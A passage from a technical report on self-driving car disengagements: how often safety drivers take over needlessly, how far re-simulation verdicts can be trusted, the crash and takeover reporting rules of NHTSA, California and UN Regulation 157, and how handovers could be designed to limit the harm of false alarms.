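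The result also depends on what counts as unnecessary. If it means only that the car would not have crashed, the precautionary takeovers were unnecessary too, and the share would be higher. But if a false alarm requires the driver to have expected a crash, some of the six may not qualify, because the class includes takeovers made out of discomfort. The reviewer had only recorded data and could not tell whether a driver expected a crash or was just uncomfortable. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and suggest asking drivers for their reasons in future.

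The share of unnecessary takeovers could be very different in a commercial fleet. Eight times in 236 km, this prototype lost track of objects it had already detected, and once it began to accelerate towards a bus, so its drivers had many real failures to respond to. The unnecessary share tends to be higher where failures are rarer.

### Who ended automated driving in California?

Studies of California's annual reports usually give the share of disengagements that drivers started, but this figure doesn't show whether the drivers needed to take over.

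Published figures for the share of disengagements started by humans run from 25% to 89%, but the 25% figure appears to be a mistake. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) attributes it to *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020), but that paper's summary says humans were more likely than the system to start a disengagement. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, gives the Boggs figure as 75%. Song and colleagues seem to have swapped the human and system shares.

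The figures from the remaining statewide studies range from 75% to 89%, based on quite different samples. Boggs and colleagues began with 159,840 disengagements from 2014 to 2018. They removed about 147,000 from two companies that had described every takeover by a driver in the same words, "operator takeover". After further exclusions, 5,731 remained, less than 4% of the total.

Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used software to classify the written descriptions in disengagement reports from 2014 to 2020, leaving out repetitive entries from Apple and Uber. Drivers had started 7,761 (82%) of the 9,511 disengagements they compared.

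Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, found a share of 77% among 39,273 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 61% of the total and Waymo for less than 3%. Khan and colleagues found shares of 89% in the reports for 2022 and 84% in those for 2023. Apple filed 73% of the reports for 2022 and 49% for 2023. Statewide figures therefore mostly reflect how a few companies tested and reported.

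Companies also decided what to report. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo left out takeovers if its simulations showed that nothing bad would have happened. They also write that in many of the reported cases drivers took over out of caution, because they had been told to do so if they had any doubts. A company that removes harmless takeovers will report few false alarms, possibly far fewer than one that reports every takeover made in doubt.

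Even when the definition stays the same, the drivers' share of disengagements can rise because the system has improved. In Waymo's 2016 report, disengagements caused by detected faults fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles in a year, while reportable takeovers by drivers fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. The drivers' share therefore rose from about 20% to about 65%.

The written descriptions are little help in telling necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 distinct descriptions in 6,584 reports for 2023, because each company tended to reuse its own template. Zhang and colleagues attributed 1,534 takeovers, about 20% of those that drivers started, to the driver rather than the car or its surroundings. This share happens to match the Munich result, but Zhang and colleagues were classifying the companies' wording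 and had no logs to show whether the car would have handled the situation.

The table compares what each percentage measures.

| Source | Denominator | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–2015 | 69 driver takeovers judged safety-relevant | Simulated contact averted | 13 (19%) |
| Schwall and colleagues, 2019 | All disengagements, at least about 27,000 | Simulated contact averted | 27 (under 0.1%) |
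| Seegert and colleagues, 2025 | 30 disengagements | Car was driving safely and legally | 6 (20%) |
| Waymo, 2014–2015 | 341 reportable disengagements | Driver started it | 20% |
| Waymo, 2015–2016 | 124 reportable disengagements | Driver started it | About 65% |
| Boggs and colleagues, 2014–2018 | 5,731 selected reports | Driver started it | 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2014–2020 | 9,511 selected reports | Driver started it | 82% |
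| Kohanpour and colleagues, mostly 2019–2022 | 39,273 reports | Driver started it | 77% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2022 | 8,216 reports | Driver started it | 89% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2023 | 6,562 reports | Driver started it | 84% |

Only the Munich test counted takeovers that a reviewer had found unnecessary.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

In its announcement of California's last annual reports, California DMV (2026) gave the disengagements and more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, but not the number of takeovers that were needed.

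The rate of unnecessary takeovers per mile should include only miles driven with a safety driver. According to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), companies drove 4,498,066 test miles in the previous year, 552,895 of them without a safety driver. Dividing unnecessary takeovers by the full total would make them look about 12% rarer than they were.

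The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the DMV's data to criticise Nuro, whose disengagements rose from 103 in 2024 to 244 in 2025 although its cars drove fewer miles. The average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646. The change could reflect worse software, harder test roads or instructions to drivers to be more cautious. If disengagements rose only because drivers were more cautious, many of the extra takeovers could have been unnecessary.

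The state's newer reports will be even less use for this purpose, because they leave out takeovers in which the vehicle was working properly.

No carmaker or regulator appears to have published a false-alarm rate for consumer cars that drive under supervision. According to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026), Tesla reported no automated test miles in California for the sixth year in a row, so the disengagement reports contain no data on how its owners use their cars.

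Counting owners' takeovers would not be enough either. The Tesla study *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* found that people also switch the system off because its driving embarrasses them or they notice that a passenger is uncomfortable. A carmaker would have to separate these cases from those in which the owner expected a crash, but owners rarely have to give a reason.

### What a proper figure would measure

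To measure false alarms properly, a company would have to ask drivers for their reason straight after each takeover. Let *N* be the number of takeovers that drivers say they made to prevent a crash. Engineers would re-simulate all of them and count those in which the system would have avoided the crash by sound driving. If that number is *F*, the share of false alarms is

*F* / *N*

The company would also have to say what it counts as sound driving, and report separately the cases that it could not decide.

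A company that wants to know how often false alarms happen needs their rate per mile, not this share. Suppose a fleet's safety drivers make 200 takeovers intended to prevent a crash over 100,000 miles, and 150 of them are false alarms. The share is 75%, and the rate is 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 miles. If better software then cuts the necessary takeovers from 50 to 10 over the same distance, while the false alarms stay at 150, the share rises to 94% but the rate does not change.

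A third figure measures how well drivers tell safe moments from dangerous ones, which the first two do not. It is the number of unnecessary takeovers divided by the number of tense moments that the car would have handled, including those in which the driver didn't take over. In the earlier example of 10,000 tense moments, this rate was only 1%, although nearly all the takeovers were unnecessary. It is the hardest of the three figures to obtain because logs usually don't record moments when a driver worries but does nothing.

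Waymo seems to have had most of what it needs to calculate *F* / *N* since at least 2016. According to its report for that year, a system automatically recorded the circumstances whenever a driver chose to take over, engineers reviewed them together with the driver's feedback, and a simulator predicted what the car would have done. Waymo would still have to combine the drivers' reasons with the simulated outcomes, and neither it nor any other company appears to have published such a comparison.

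## How far can the verdict of a replay be trusted?

A re-simulation is most trustworthy when the simulated car stays close to the recorded path and misses everything by a wide margin, and when the outcome does not depend on how anyone else reacts. If the verdict depends on half a second or half a metre, a small error in the simulation can reverse it. The company's engineers can check for most of these errors, but outsiders usually cannot, because the company holds the log, the software and the simulator.

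### Would other people have reacted in time?

Small errors in the models of other road users can change a replay's verdict. In the earlier example of a car slowing for a pedestrian, suppose the driver behind follows at 8 metres instead of 15. The cars stay 2 metres apart if this driver reacts after 1.5 seconds, but collide if the reaction takes 2 seconds.

A model that reacts too late produces collisions that real people would have avoided, which makes takeovers look necessary, while a model that reacts too early makes them look unnecessary.

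UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that drive a car on motorways, contains two driver models that show how large such errors can be. Where the regulation sets no specific requirement, the system must limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the text published by MarkLines. The two models represent such a driver, and carmakers and the authorities that approve their cars may use them as guidance.

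*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from the SHRP2 driving study. In each, another vehicle cut in abruptly and the driver braked and avoided it. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a steady speed and used each model to determine when the car would brake.

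| | Fixed-delay model | Graded model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later than the real driver | 27 | 10 |
| Did not brake | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the real driver | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model treats another car as cutting in once it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then waits 1.15 seconds and brakes hard, but only if the cars are less than 2 seconds from colliding. The delay is the same however fast the other car moves sideways. During the delay, a car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s shifts about 0.6 metres, while one moving at 2 m/s shifts 2.3 metres and is well into the next lane. All three crashes involved vehicles that cut in quickly.

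The graded model predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the threat. It avoided every crash, but partly by braking more readily than people do. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the real driver, and in one it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

The test covers only one type of conflict, and the sample excluded drivers who were distracted or who steered away. It also didn't directly assess the models that companies use to judge takeovers. Waymo's models are proprietary, and Schwall and colleagues warned that future versions of them might give different outcomes for the same events. But the UN models, which had official status, differed from real drivers by enough to change the verdict in a close case.

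Roy-Singh and colleagues explain that the results of Nuro's method are very sensitive to the moment from which reaction times are counted, even though the method does not rely on a single reaction time. Nuro's software chooses that moment using simple rules and a person checks it, but two careful reviewers could choose moments half a second apart.

Companies can test their models on near-crashes in which the real response is known, as Olleja and colleagues did. For a single takeover, they can also state the longest reaction time that would have prevented contact, which is about 1.8 seconds in the example with the 8-metre gap. A reader who doubts the company's model can then judge whether an ordinary driver would have reacted that quickly.

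### Does the simulated car drive like the real one?

Applied Intuition recommends testing the simulator by re-simulating parts of the log in which nobody took over. The software was driving in those parts, so the log records what it did. If the simulated car drifts from the recorded path, the simulator is wrong.

Engineers can use the size of the drift to judge which verdicts to trust. Suppose that after five seconds the simulated car is within half a metre of the real one in 95% of such stretches. Engineers could then trust a re-simulation in which the car stops 3 metres short of a queue, but not one in which it stops only 30 centimetres short.

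But most driving is uneventful, and a simulator that reproduces gentle cruising may still get hard braking wrong. The test should therefore include stretches in which the software braked hard or steered around something by itself. The test also cannot reveal errors that appear only away from the recorded path, because an accurate simulated car never leaves that path.

A replay can wrongly judge a takeover unnecessary when something was hidden from the car's sensors. Suppose a safety driver stops before a junction where a parked van hides a cyclist. The software would have driven on, and the cyclist would have come into view. The re-simulation may contain no cyclist, because the real sensors never recorded one. Correcting the positions of detected objects does not add the missing cyclist. Engineers can map the areas that were hidden from the real car and treat the verdict as undecided if the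 simulated car passes close to one.

Li and colleagues' method of trusting only the steps near the recorded path serves a similar purpose for software that needs generated camera images. A company that uses this method should report how many takeovers it could not judge. If the company omits those takeovers without saying so, its published results will over-represent takeovers by braking, which are easier to simulate than swerves.

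Timing is another source of error. Companies often re-simulate on cloud computers that are much slower than the one in the car. Applied Intuition warns that the driving software can then fall behind the simulation and react late, and the result may vary from run to run. At 15 m/s, a lag of 0.2 seconds moves the stopping point by 3 metres, which can turn a safe stop into a collision.

Running each re-simulation several times exposes a lag only if it varies, but the test on stretches without a takeover exposes a constant one. Engineers can also pause the simulated clock until the software has finished each calculation. This removes delays caused by a slow simulation computer, but it can also hide a delay that occurred in the car if the car's own computer was overloaded when the driver took over. To rule that out, they have to compare the replay's timing with the time stamps in the log.

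### Near misses and unlikely collisions

In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, describes a hypothetical company that reports a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. A safety driver takes over because the car is about to pass close to a pedestrian. Koopman thinks the company can reasonably leave the takeover out if the car would have missed the pedestrian by 10 or 20 feet, but should count it if the car would have missed by one inch. The company's rule leaves it out in both cases.

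Olleja and colleagues studied 38 events that trained reviewers had classed as near-crashes. When they simulated these events with no reaction from the driver, 14 ended without contact. A test based only on contact would have classified the braking in those 14 as unnecessary, though few people would say that the drivers were wrong to brake.

To show near misses, the company can report, for every takeover, the smallest distance between the simulated car and anyone else, and how hard either had to brake. According to Schwall and colleagues, Waymo looks for near misses as well as collisions when it analyses disengagements, but their Phoenix study lists only contacts.

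A single simulation can also miss an unlikely collision that a probability like Nuro's can reflect. That probability is still incomplete, because Roy-Singh and colleagues varied only the other person's behaviour. They note that the same method could also account for delays in the simulation and errors in how the simulated car follows its planned path.

Engineers cannot check a single estimate of how likely a collision was without the takeover, because the driver did take over. They can only check such estimates across many conflicts whose outcomes are known. If the method gives each of 200 such conflicts a 10% chance of a collision, about 20 should have ended in one. A method that passes this test is useful for judging a fleet's record, but it cannot settle whether a particular driver was right to take over.

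### The company judges its own software

The company that runs the re-simulation decides which takeovers to simulate, which driver model to use, when the other person's reaction begins and how narrow a miss counts as safe driving. These choices affect the verdict, and the company benefits if the verdict is that the software would have handled the situation safely. In Mountain View, that verdict moved the blame from the software to the driver, and Waymo did not share the underlying evidence.

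Companies have a strong reason to be honest internally, because a fault that an overly favorable simulation hides will still be there when they remove the safety driver. They have more incentive to exaggerate the software's performance in figures that investors, regulators and journalists will read.

Koopman argues that when the public ranks companies by disengagements, a company has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in its own favour, and outsiders can't tell how it filtered them. He doesn't accuse any company of doing this on purpose. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo filtered its reports by simulation. But Google's first report included 56 takeovers for which simulation showed no contact, so companies have not always filtered as crudely as the one in Koopman's example.

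He also worries that companies may encourage drivers to wait longer before taking over, because a company that tells them to take over early looks worse in the rankings. In another of his hypothetical cases, a driver lets the car run a red light late at night because nobody is around and a takeover would worsen the company's numbers. Re-simulation would not reveal this, because there is no takeover to simulate.

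The companies replied that unfiltered counts mislead too. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article by the law firm Fenwick, collects their objections. Waymo wrote that the disengagement figures gave no "relevant insights" into its technology, and the head of another company called them "woefully inadequate" as a sign of readiness. Miles on empty roads in good weather are easier than miles in San Francisco. A company might also test its newest and least reliable software in California while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona, where it did not have to file such reports.

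These objections are sound, and Koopman makes several of them himself. They show that a raw count is a poor measure of progress, but not that a company's filtered count is better, because a reader who cannot see what the company removed has even less information. Publishing every takeover with its simulated distance and severity would answer both complaints. The Fenwick article itself urges companies to share data from virtual testing.

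The California DMV dropped the old reports because they did not provide "meaningful safety insights". In the reports that replace them, a company must include every takeover made in response to a system failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations", in the words of the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, so it can no longer leave out a failure because the car hit nothing in simulation.

But the company still decides whether there was a failure. If a car brakes late for a queue and the driver steps in, the company could describe this as degraded performance or as a cautious driver interrupting a car that was working normally. Only the first description leads to a report. A simulation can't excuse a failure once the company has acknowledged one, but it can influence which description the company chooses.

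### What companies must record and report

Three sets of rules matter most here. California's testing rules apply to companies that test automated vehicles in the state. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies across the United States to report crashes. UN Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars approved under it to have a data recorder.

| Rule | When it applies | What the company must record or report |
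|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reporting | The system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash | A crash report, due within five days if the crash was serious |
| California, collisions | Any crash in the state that is reportable under the federal order | The full federal report |
| California, sensor recorder | A collision in autonomous mode | At least 30 seconds of sensor data from before the collision, in read-only form, kept for three years |
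| California, system failures | A test driver takes over because of a failure | The date, time, place and cause, every month |
| California, hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | The speed lost, what triggered the braking, how far away it was and how fast the gap was closing, every month |
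| UN Regulation 157 | A Level 3 system is in use | When the system was in control |

Because of the 30-second window in the federal order, a company is not excused from reporting a crash if its safety driver switched the system off just before impact. A vehicle can also count as involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if its swerve makes another car hit a wall. The five-day deadline applies if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, it also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away, and companies must report many minor crashes monthly.

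The rules for Level 2 consumer cars are looser. A carmaker does not have to report a crash that causes only a tow-away or minor damage. If an owner takes over needlessly and dents another car, the federal data will probably omit the crash.

Outsiders do not see everything that companies send to NHTSA, because companies may ask it to keep confidential the written account of the crash, the software version, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. The data also depend on how companies classify their own systems. NHTSA says that under earlier versions of its crash-reporting order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and others did the reverse.

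The recorder under Regulation 157 has a narrower purpose. It is mainly meant to help monitor safety and show when the Level 3 system was in control, according to minutes of a UN working party published by GlobalAutoRegs. It stores time-stamped events, such as the system switching off, rather than what the sensors detected. The system cannot switch on unless the recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a drive, the car must ask the driver to take over.

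### Could an outsider re-run a disputed takeover?

No outsider could check a replay's verdict from public records alone. None of the reporting rules requires a company to hand over its driving software or simulator, and most unnecessary takeovers leave no public record because they involve no crash or system failure.

A collision like the one in Mountain View would leave more evidence today than it did in 2018. NHTSA would receive a report within five days, because a motorcyclist was hit and the software had been driving moments earlier. California's DMV would receive the same report, including the written account. The DMV could also demand technical data from the 30 seconds before the collision, such as camera footage with the tracked vehicles marked, their distances, and the software's braking and steering commands.

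With that material, an expert could check whether the software had detected the motorcycle and whether it had begun to brake for the merging car. But Waymo's claim about the passenger car depended on what the software would have done next, and the expert would need to run the software to check that.

The requirement for a sensor recorder also has a gap, because it covers only collisions that happen while the vehicle is in autonomous mode. The Mountain View minivan was under manual control when it hit the motorcycle. Under a literal reading of the rule, a company does not have to preserve the raw sensor data from such a crash, although many companies would keep it anyway. This omission is unfortunate for disputed takeovers, because the driver is always in control by the time anything goes wrong.

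A takeover without a crash is even harder to check. If the company reports a system failure, the DMV can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor information from before the event. A re-simulation also needs the seconds afterwards, to show how other people moved. The DMV could ask for those too, because its list of what it may request is not exhaustive, but this rule doesn't require the company to have kept them.

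In a Level 3 car approved under Regulation 157, an investigator could tell when the driver took over but not what the car had detected or was about to do.

### What an independent check would need

An examiner who wanted to re-run a takeover would need

- the complete log, from well before the takeover until the re-simulated car would have stopped or passed the danger
- the exact software version, with its map and settings, and a computer that runs it at the same speed as the one in the car
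- the simulator and its models of other road users, with the results of tests on near-crashes and on stretches without a takeover
- the driver's reason for taking over, recorded before anyone told the driver the verdict.

The examiner would also have to choose which takeovers to re-run, including some that the company had classed as harmless. Otherwise the company could submit only the cases that suit it. To show that nobody has altered a log, the company could send the examiner a digital fingerprint of it on the day of the drive. This is a short code calculated from the file, and an edited file would produce a different code.

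Companies will not want competitors to see their software, but the examiner can test it without reading the code. The company could run the software on its own computers while the examiner supplies the scenes and watches the results. The examiner could then change a detail, such as the reaction time of the driver behind, and see whether the verdict stays the same.

*Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to share test data through a trusted body, with more detail for disengagements, near-crashes and crashes. One reason is ethical: people who share the road with test cars bear some of the risk without having agreed to it, while the companies gain most of the knowledge. The paper also argues that sharing would make testing safer, since a situation that is dangerous for one company's car is likely to be dangerous for another's. It cites a US aviation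 programme that already pools safety data.

California's new hard-braking reports could support a small first test of a company's replays. They identify moments when the software itself reacted to a danger, so the company's log shows what the software did. A regulator could pick twenty of these events at random and ask the company to re-simulate them from a few seconds earlier, without giving the simulator the time when the real car braked. If the simulated car often brakes at a different moment, the company's verdicts on takeovers deserve little trust.

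## How can handovers be designed to prevent false alarms or limit their harm?

A car can prevent some false alarms by showing the driver what it has detected and what it is about to do, or by braking early enough for the driver to feel it. If the driver takes over anyway, the takeover will usually do the least harm when the car keeps steering in its lane while the driver brakes.

A reassuring signal can stop people from acting when they should, and a car that limits what a mistaken driver can do may also limit a driver who is right to take over.

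### An alert that made people intervene less

For *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people at Coventry University to act as remote operators. In four 15-minute trials, each person monitored 3, 5, 7 or 9 videos that stood in for automated vehicles. The vehicles occasionally stopped, for about 20 seconds on average, and the participant had to decide whether each one was stuck and, if so, pass it to an imaginary colleague.

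Each video had a coloured border, a message such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights" and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. After ten seconds the border usually turned amber, which meant the vehicle was expected to move again soon. In each trial, the researchers withheld the amber alert from one vehicle's last stop. Half of these stops needed an intervention.

When the alert was missing, people intervened more, both when it was unnecessary (*Z* = −3.17, *p* = .002) and when it was needed (*Z* = −2.86, *p* = .004). The researchers had expected them to overlook stuck vehicles. Dividing *Z* by the square root of the number of participants gives effect sizes of about 0.65 and 0.58, both above 0.5, the usual threshold for a large effect.

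In signal detection terms, the alert seems to have raised people's threshold for acting, but the results do not show that it helped them tell stuck vehicles from waiting ones.

People were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still (*r* = 0.83). Stops for passengers to get in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and led to 54% of all unnecessary interventions. One participant explained that the stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without new information.

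A weakness of the experiment is that participants had learned to expect the amber alert after ten seconds, so they may have taken its absence for a fault. People who had never seen the alert might have intervened less often.

The result applies only partly to a driver in the car. The vehicles were stationary, nobody steered or braked, and participants could wait for tens of seconds without risking a crash. A safety driver approaching a stopped queue may have a second and a half to decide. The study supports the idea that people hold back when they can see that a vehicle has detected its situation, but it does not show that a driver would read and believe such a signal in time.

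Bogg and Birrell recommend showing a confirming message when the vehicle is handling the situation and no message when its confidence is low. In a car, a broken display would then also prompt the driver to act, because it would show no message. But the driver would have to notice within about a second that the message was missing.

### What a driver would need to see

In the earlier example of the stopped queue, a symbol on the windscreen could show the driver from the start that the car had detected the queue. The Munich field test suggests this would help, since most of the unnecessary takeovers in that test happened as the van approached an object it had already detected.

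In Tempe, however, Uber's software detected the pedestrian but did not predict her path, so a display that only outlined detected objects could have reassured even an attentive driver. A better display would also show the car's plan, for example by drawing a line on the road where the car is due to stop. If the line was missing or lay beyond the last car in a queue, the driver would know to brake. The line would also have to disappear as soon as the software stopped tracking the queue.

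Braking earlier gives the driver stronger evidence than a picture of a plan. Suppose the software in the queue example began braking gently, at 2 m/s², where the driver would have. The original software brakes later and more firmly. The table compares the two at the driver's last chance to decide on an emergency stop.

| | Brakes at 3 m/s² from 1.25 s | Brakes at 2 m/s² from 0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed lost after 1.5 s | 0.75 m/s | 3 m/s |
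| Distance behind a car that has not braked | 0.09 m | 2.25 m |

With the gentler braking, the driver would have felt the car slowing for a second and a half. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, but it fits the accounts of Tesla owners who took over because the car did not act as early as they would have.

To brake early, the software has to act on evidence from further away, so it will sometimes slow down unnecessarily and annoy passengers and the drivers behind. Starting with light braking, which the software can release if the hazard disappears, would make these slowdowns less disruptive.

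Regulators already require some of this information. Under UN Regulation 157, a Level 3 car must display a visual signal during an emergency manoeuvre, which includes any braking above 5 m/s². That signal comes too late to prevent many false alarms, because worried drivers often take over before the car brakes that hard. For supervised Level 2 cars, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires the system to give drivers enough information to supervise it.

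### When more information does not help

Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, reviewed 25 simulator studies of displays, sounds and vibrations for drivers who could look away from the road. Seventeen results showed faster responses to a takeover request, eight showed no significant effect and three showed slower responses. (These add up to 28, although the review gives a total of 27.)

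In two of the three negative results, researchers had added text or an icon to a sound-only request. In the third, they had added augmented reality (graphics overlaid on the view of the road) to a vibration-only request. Kim and colleagues suggest that information overload may explain such results. But all five studies that measured awareness found that the additional information helped drivers understand the situation, and four of those effects were significant.

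Drivers responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual requests. In one experiment in the review, with 101 participants, drivers began to brake or steer 2.29 seconds after a visual request, 1.54 seconds after a sound and 1.47 seconds after a vibration.

None of this measures false alarms, because the car had signalled every driver to take over. A signal that makes people act quickly could cause a needless takeover if the car used it to report that all was well. The Dutch driving assessors who pressed the buttons before they knew why show how easily this could happen. A car should therefore use clearly different signals to show that it has detected a hazard and to tell the driver to take over.

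How much the car explains also matters. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car with a spoken assistant. One version of the assistant announced what was about to happen and gave the reason only if the driver asked, while the other gave both together. The information was always accurate for some participants and accurate 67% of the time for others.

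Drivers found the version of the assistant that waited for questions more natural, and thought it responded faster. With both versions, drivers who received accurate information took over sooner than those with the unreliable assistant. They also obeyed takeover requests more often, but only when the assistant waited for questions.

Earlier studies reviewed by Taylor and colleagues found mixed effects from giving people more information. Mourant and colleagues (2015) found that extra spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of a reliable collision-avoidance system. Entin and Entin (1996) found that in a target-recognition task, more explanation led to the best performance when the assistant was reliable and the worst when it was unreliable. Bhaskara and colleagues (2020) found that under time pressure, people performed better when they saw a system's plan and the expected outcome than when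 they also saw its reasoning.

This favours briefly showing the driver the detected hazard and the planned stop as the car approaches a queue. The car can display the reasons afterwards.

### Brake, accelerator or steering wheel?

UN Regulation 157 has different override provisions for different driver controls. The table gives these provisions, from the text that MarkLines publishes. A "transition demand" is the regulation's term for a takeover request.

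| Paragraph | What the driver does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3.1 | Steers | This overrides the car's steering if the driver's input exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which varies with signs of the driver's attention. |
| 6.3.2 | Brakes | This overrides the car's speed control if the driver brakes harder than the system or holds the car at a standstill. |
| 6.3.3 | Accelerates | This may override the speed control, but must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. |
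| 6.3.4 | Presses either pedal beyond a threshold | The car immediately issues a transition demand. |
| 6.3.5 | Uses the indicator | The car issues a transition demand. |
| 6.3.6 | Does something that would itself cause a collision | The system may reduce or suppress the effect of the steering, brake or accelerator input. |
| 6.2.5.3 | Tries to switch off the system during an emergency manoeuvre | The system may delay switching off until the risk of an imminent collision has passed. |

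Pressing the brake or accelerator switches the whole system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. If the driver brakes with both hands off the wheel, the car slows, but the system keeps steering and prompts the driver to take control. This works well in a false alarm because the car slows more than necessary but stays in its lane.

The accelerator carries a different risk, because a driver who thinks the car is braking for no reason may press it and hit something that the sensors have detected and the driver has not. The regulation is stricter here and lets the car limit the accelerator's effect.

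When a driver acts on a false belief, steering is usually the most dangerous response, as the Mountain View collision showed. The regulation's threshold is meant to keep an accidental knock to the wheel from triggering a takeover, but a frightened driver will easily exceed it.

These provisions apply to Level 3 cars on motorways. A company testing a vehicle with a safety driver can choose its own handover design, subject to local rules.

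### Switching the system off or adjusting it

After a full disengagement, a startled driver suddenly has to steer, control the speed and watch the traffic. A temporary adjustment demands less of the driver, who might brake a little harder than the system or move the car slightly to one side while the system continues to do everything else. UN Regulation 171 uses "driver override" to mean a temporary intervention of this kind with the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering.

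*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* compared two ways of dividing the steering between driver and system, in a simulator experiment where the car silently steered towards a motorcycle. In shared control, both could turn the wheel at the same time. In traded control, a push of more than 0.2 newton metres gave the driver full control of the steering, and the system gradually took it back once the driver had pushed less than this for over a second. Each of the 24 participants drove four trials in each mode.

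With shared control, drivers reacted sooner (by 1.33 standard deviations), kept more time between themselves and a collision (0.35), and did not have to push as hard at the most difficult moment (0.57). The difference in reaction time may be partly an artefact, because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. The participants were young people from a university, and the researchers deliberately kept both designs simple.

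Shared control did not make the drive smoother, nor did it clearly change how much the driver and the system worked against each other. Drivers took over more often with it, perhaps only to make small corrections to the car's path. These would matter little if they were harmless, but a company that counted each one as a disengagement would record far more disengagements.

A temporary adjustment can also leave the driver unsure who is controlling what. Regulation 157 reduces this risk after a full disengagement by requiring a visual warning and banning the car from switching automatically to another system that continuously steers or controls speed.

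Handovers can also do less harm if the system lets go of the wheel gradually. Suppose a driver pushes with 3 newton metres while the system pushes back with 2. If the system lets go at once, the net push jumps from 1 to 3, and the car may swerve further than the driver intended. Fading the system's push out over half a second would give the driver time to ease off. Regulation 157 permits a version of this, in which the car gradually reduces its steering support after the system switches off.

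Fading out automated control slowly would be harmful if the system was steering towards something it had not detected. The car could give up control faster when the driver pushes harder, but drivers who are wrongly afraid may push just as hard as those facing a real danger.

### How well do people drive just after taking over?

*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* measured how steadily 104 people drove in the four seconds after taking over from an automated car in a virtual-reality simulator. They made 304 takeovers, some at the car's request and others at a time they chose. The table shows the averages for first takeovers, and a lower index means steadier driving.

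| | Chosen by the driver (109) | Requested by the car (133) |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways index | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Forward index | 0.84 | 1.45 |
| Average acceleration | −0.50 m/s² | −0.94 m/s² |

Both indices differ by more than one standard deviation, a large gap. The forward index also improved with practice, to 0.68 for second takeovers and 0.59 for later ones, although these figures come from only 37 and 14 takeovers, respectively.

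Differences in the driving task probably explain part of the gap. A requested takeover could mean steering round a broken-down car, which makes anyone's driving less steady. Drivers who chose to take over did so for comfort or because they preferred to drive, so they could pick a quiet moment.

A false alarm has features of both kinds of takeover, because the driver starts it but acts in a hurry to avoid a crash they wrongly expect. These results therefore do not show that drivers would be steady after a false alarm. To find out, researchers would have to make participants doubt a car that was working properly and measure how steadily they drove in the seconds after taking over.

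### Protection that stays on after the takeover

If the driver takes over by mistake, the car may still have the information it needs to prevent a collision. Paragraph 6.2.6 of Regulation 157 requires emergency braking, stability control, emergency steering and similar systems to stay active when the automated system switches off.

Emergency braking would have done little to prevent the Mountain View collision, because it guards against obstacles ahead and the motorcycle came from behind. Preventing it would have taken a system that monitored the neighbouring lane. Regulation 157 already requires automated systems to make such checks. Before an ordinary lane change, the system must aim not to make an approaching vehicle in the next lane slow down. If that is unavoidable, the other vehicle must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². It would make sense to run the same check when a driver swerves,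 and to warn the driver or stop the car from moving over if the lane is occupied.

A warning is the milder choice, but it is hard to time. A light in the door mirror can come on before the driver starts to steer, but a driver who is staring at another car may not see it. A sound that starts with the swerve is easier to notice but may come too late.

### Should the car ever resist the driver?

Paragraph 6.3.6 of Regulation 157 allows but does not require a system to reduce or suppress the effect of the driver's input if the system has detected "an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". The provision covers every control, so a system could weaken a swerve towards a motorcycle or soften a needless emergency stop with a lorry close behind.

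One objection is that the system may be wrong. The provision handles some kinds of error better than others.

- The car has missed a hazard ahead, and the neighbouring lane is empty. The driver swerves, the system detects no danger in this, and it has no reason to resist.
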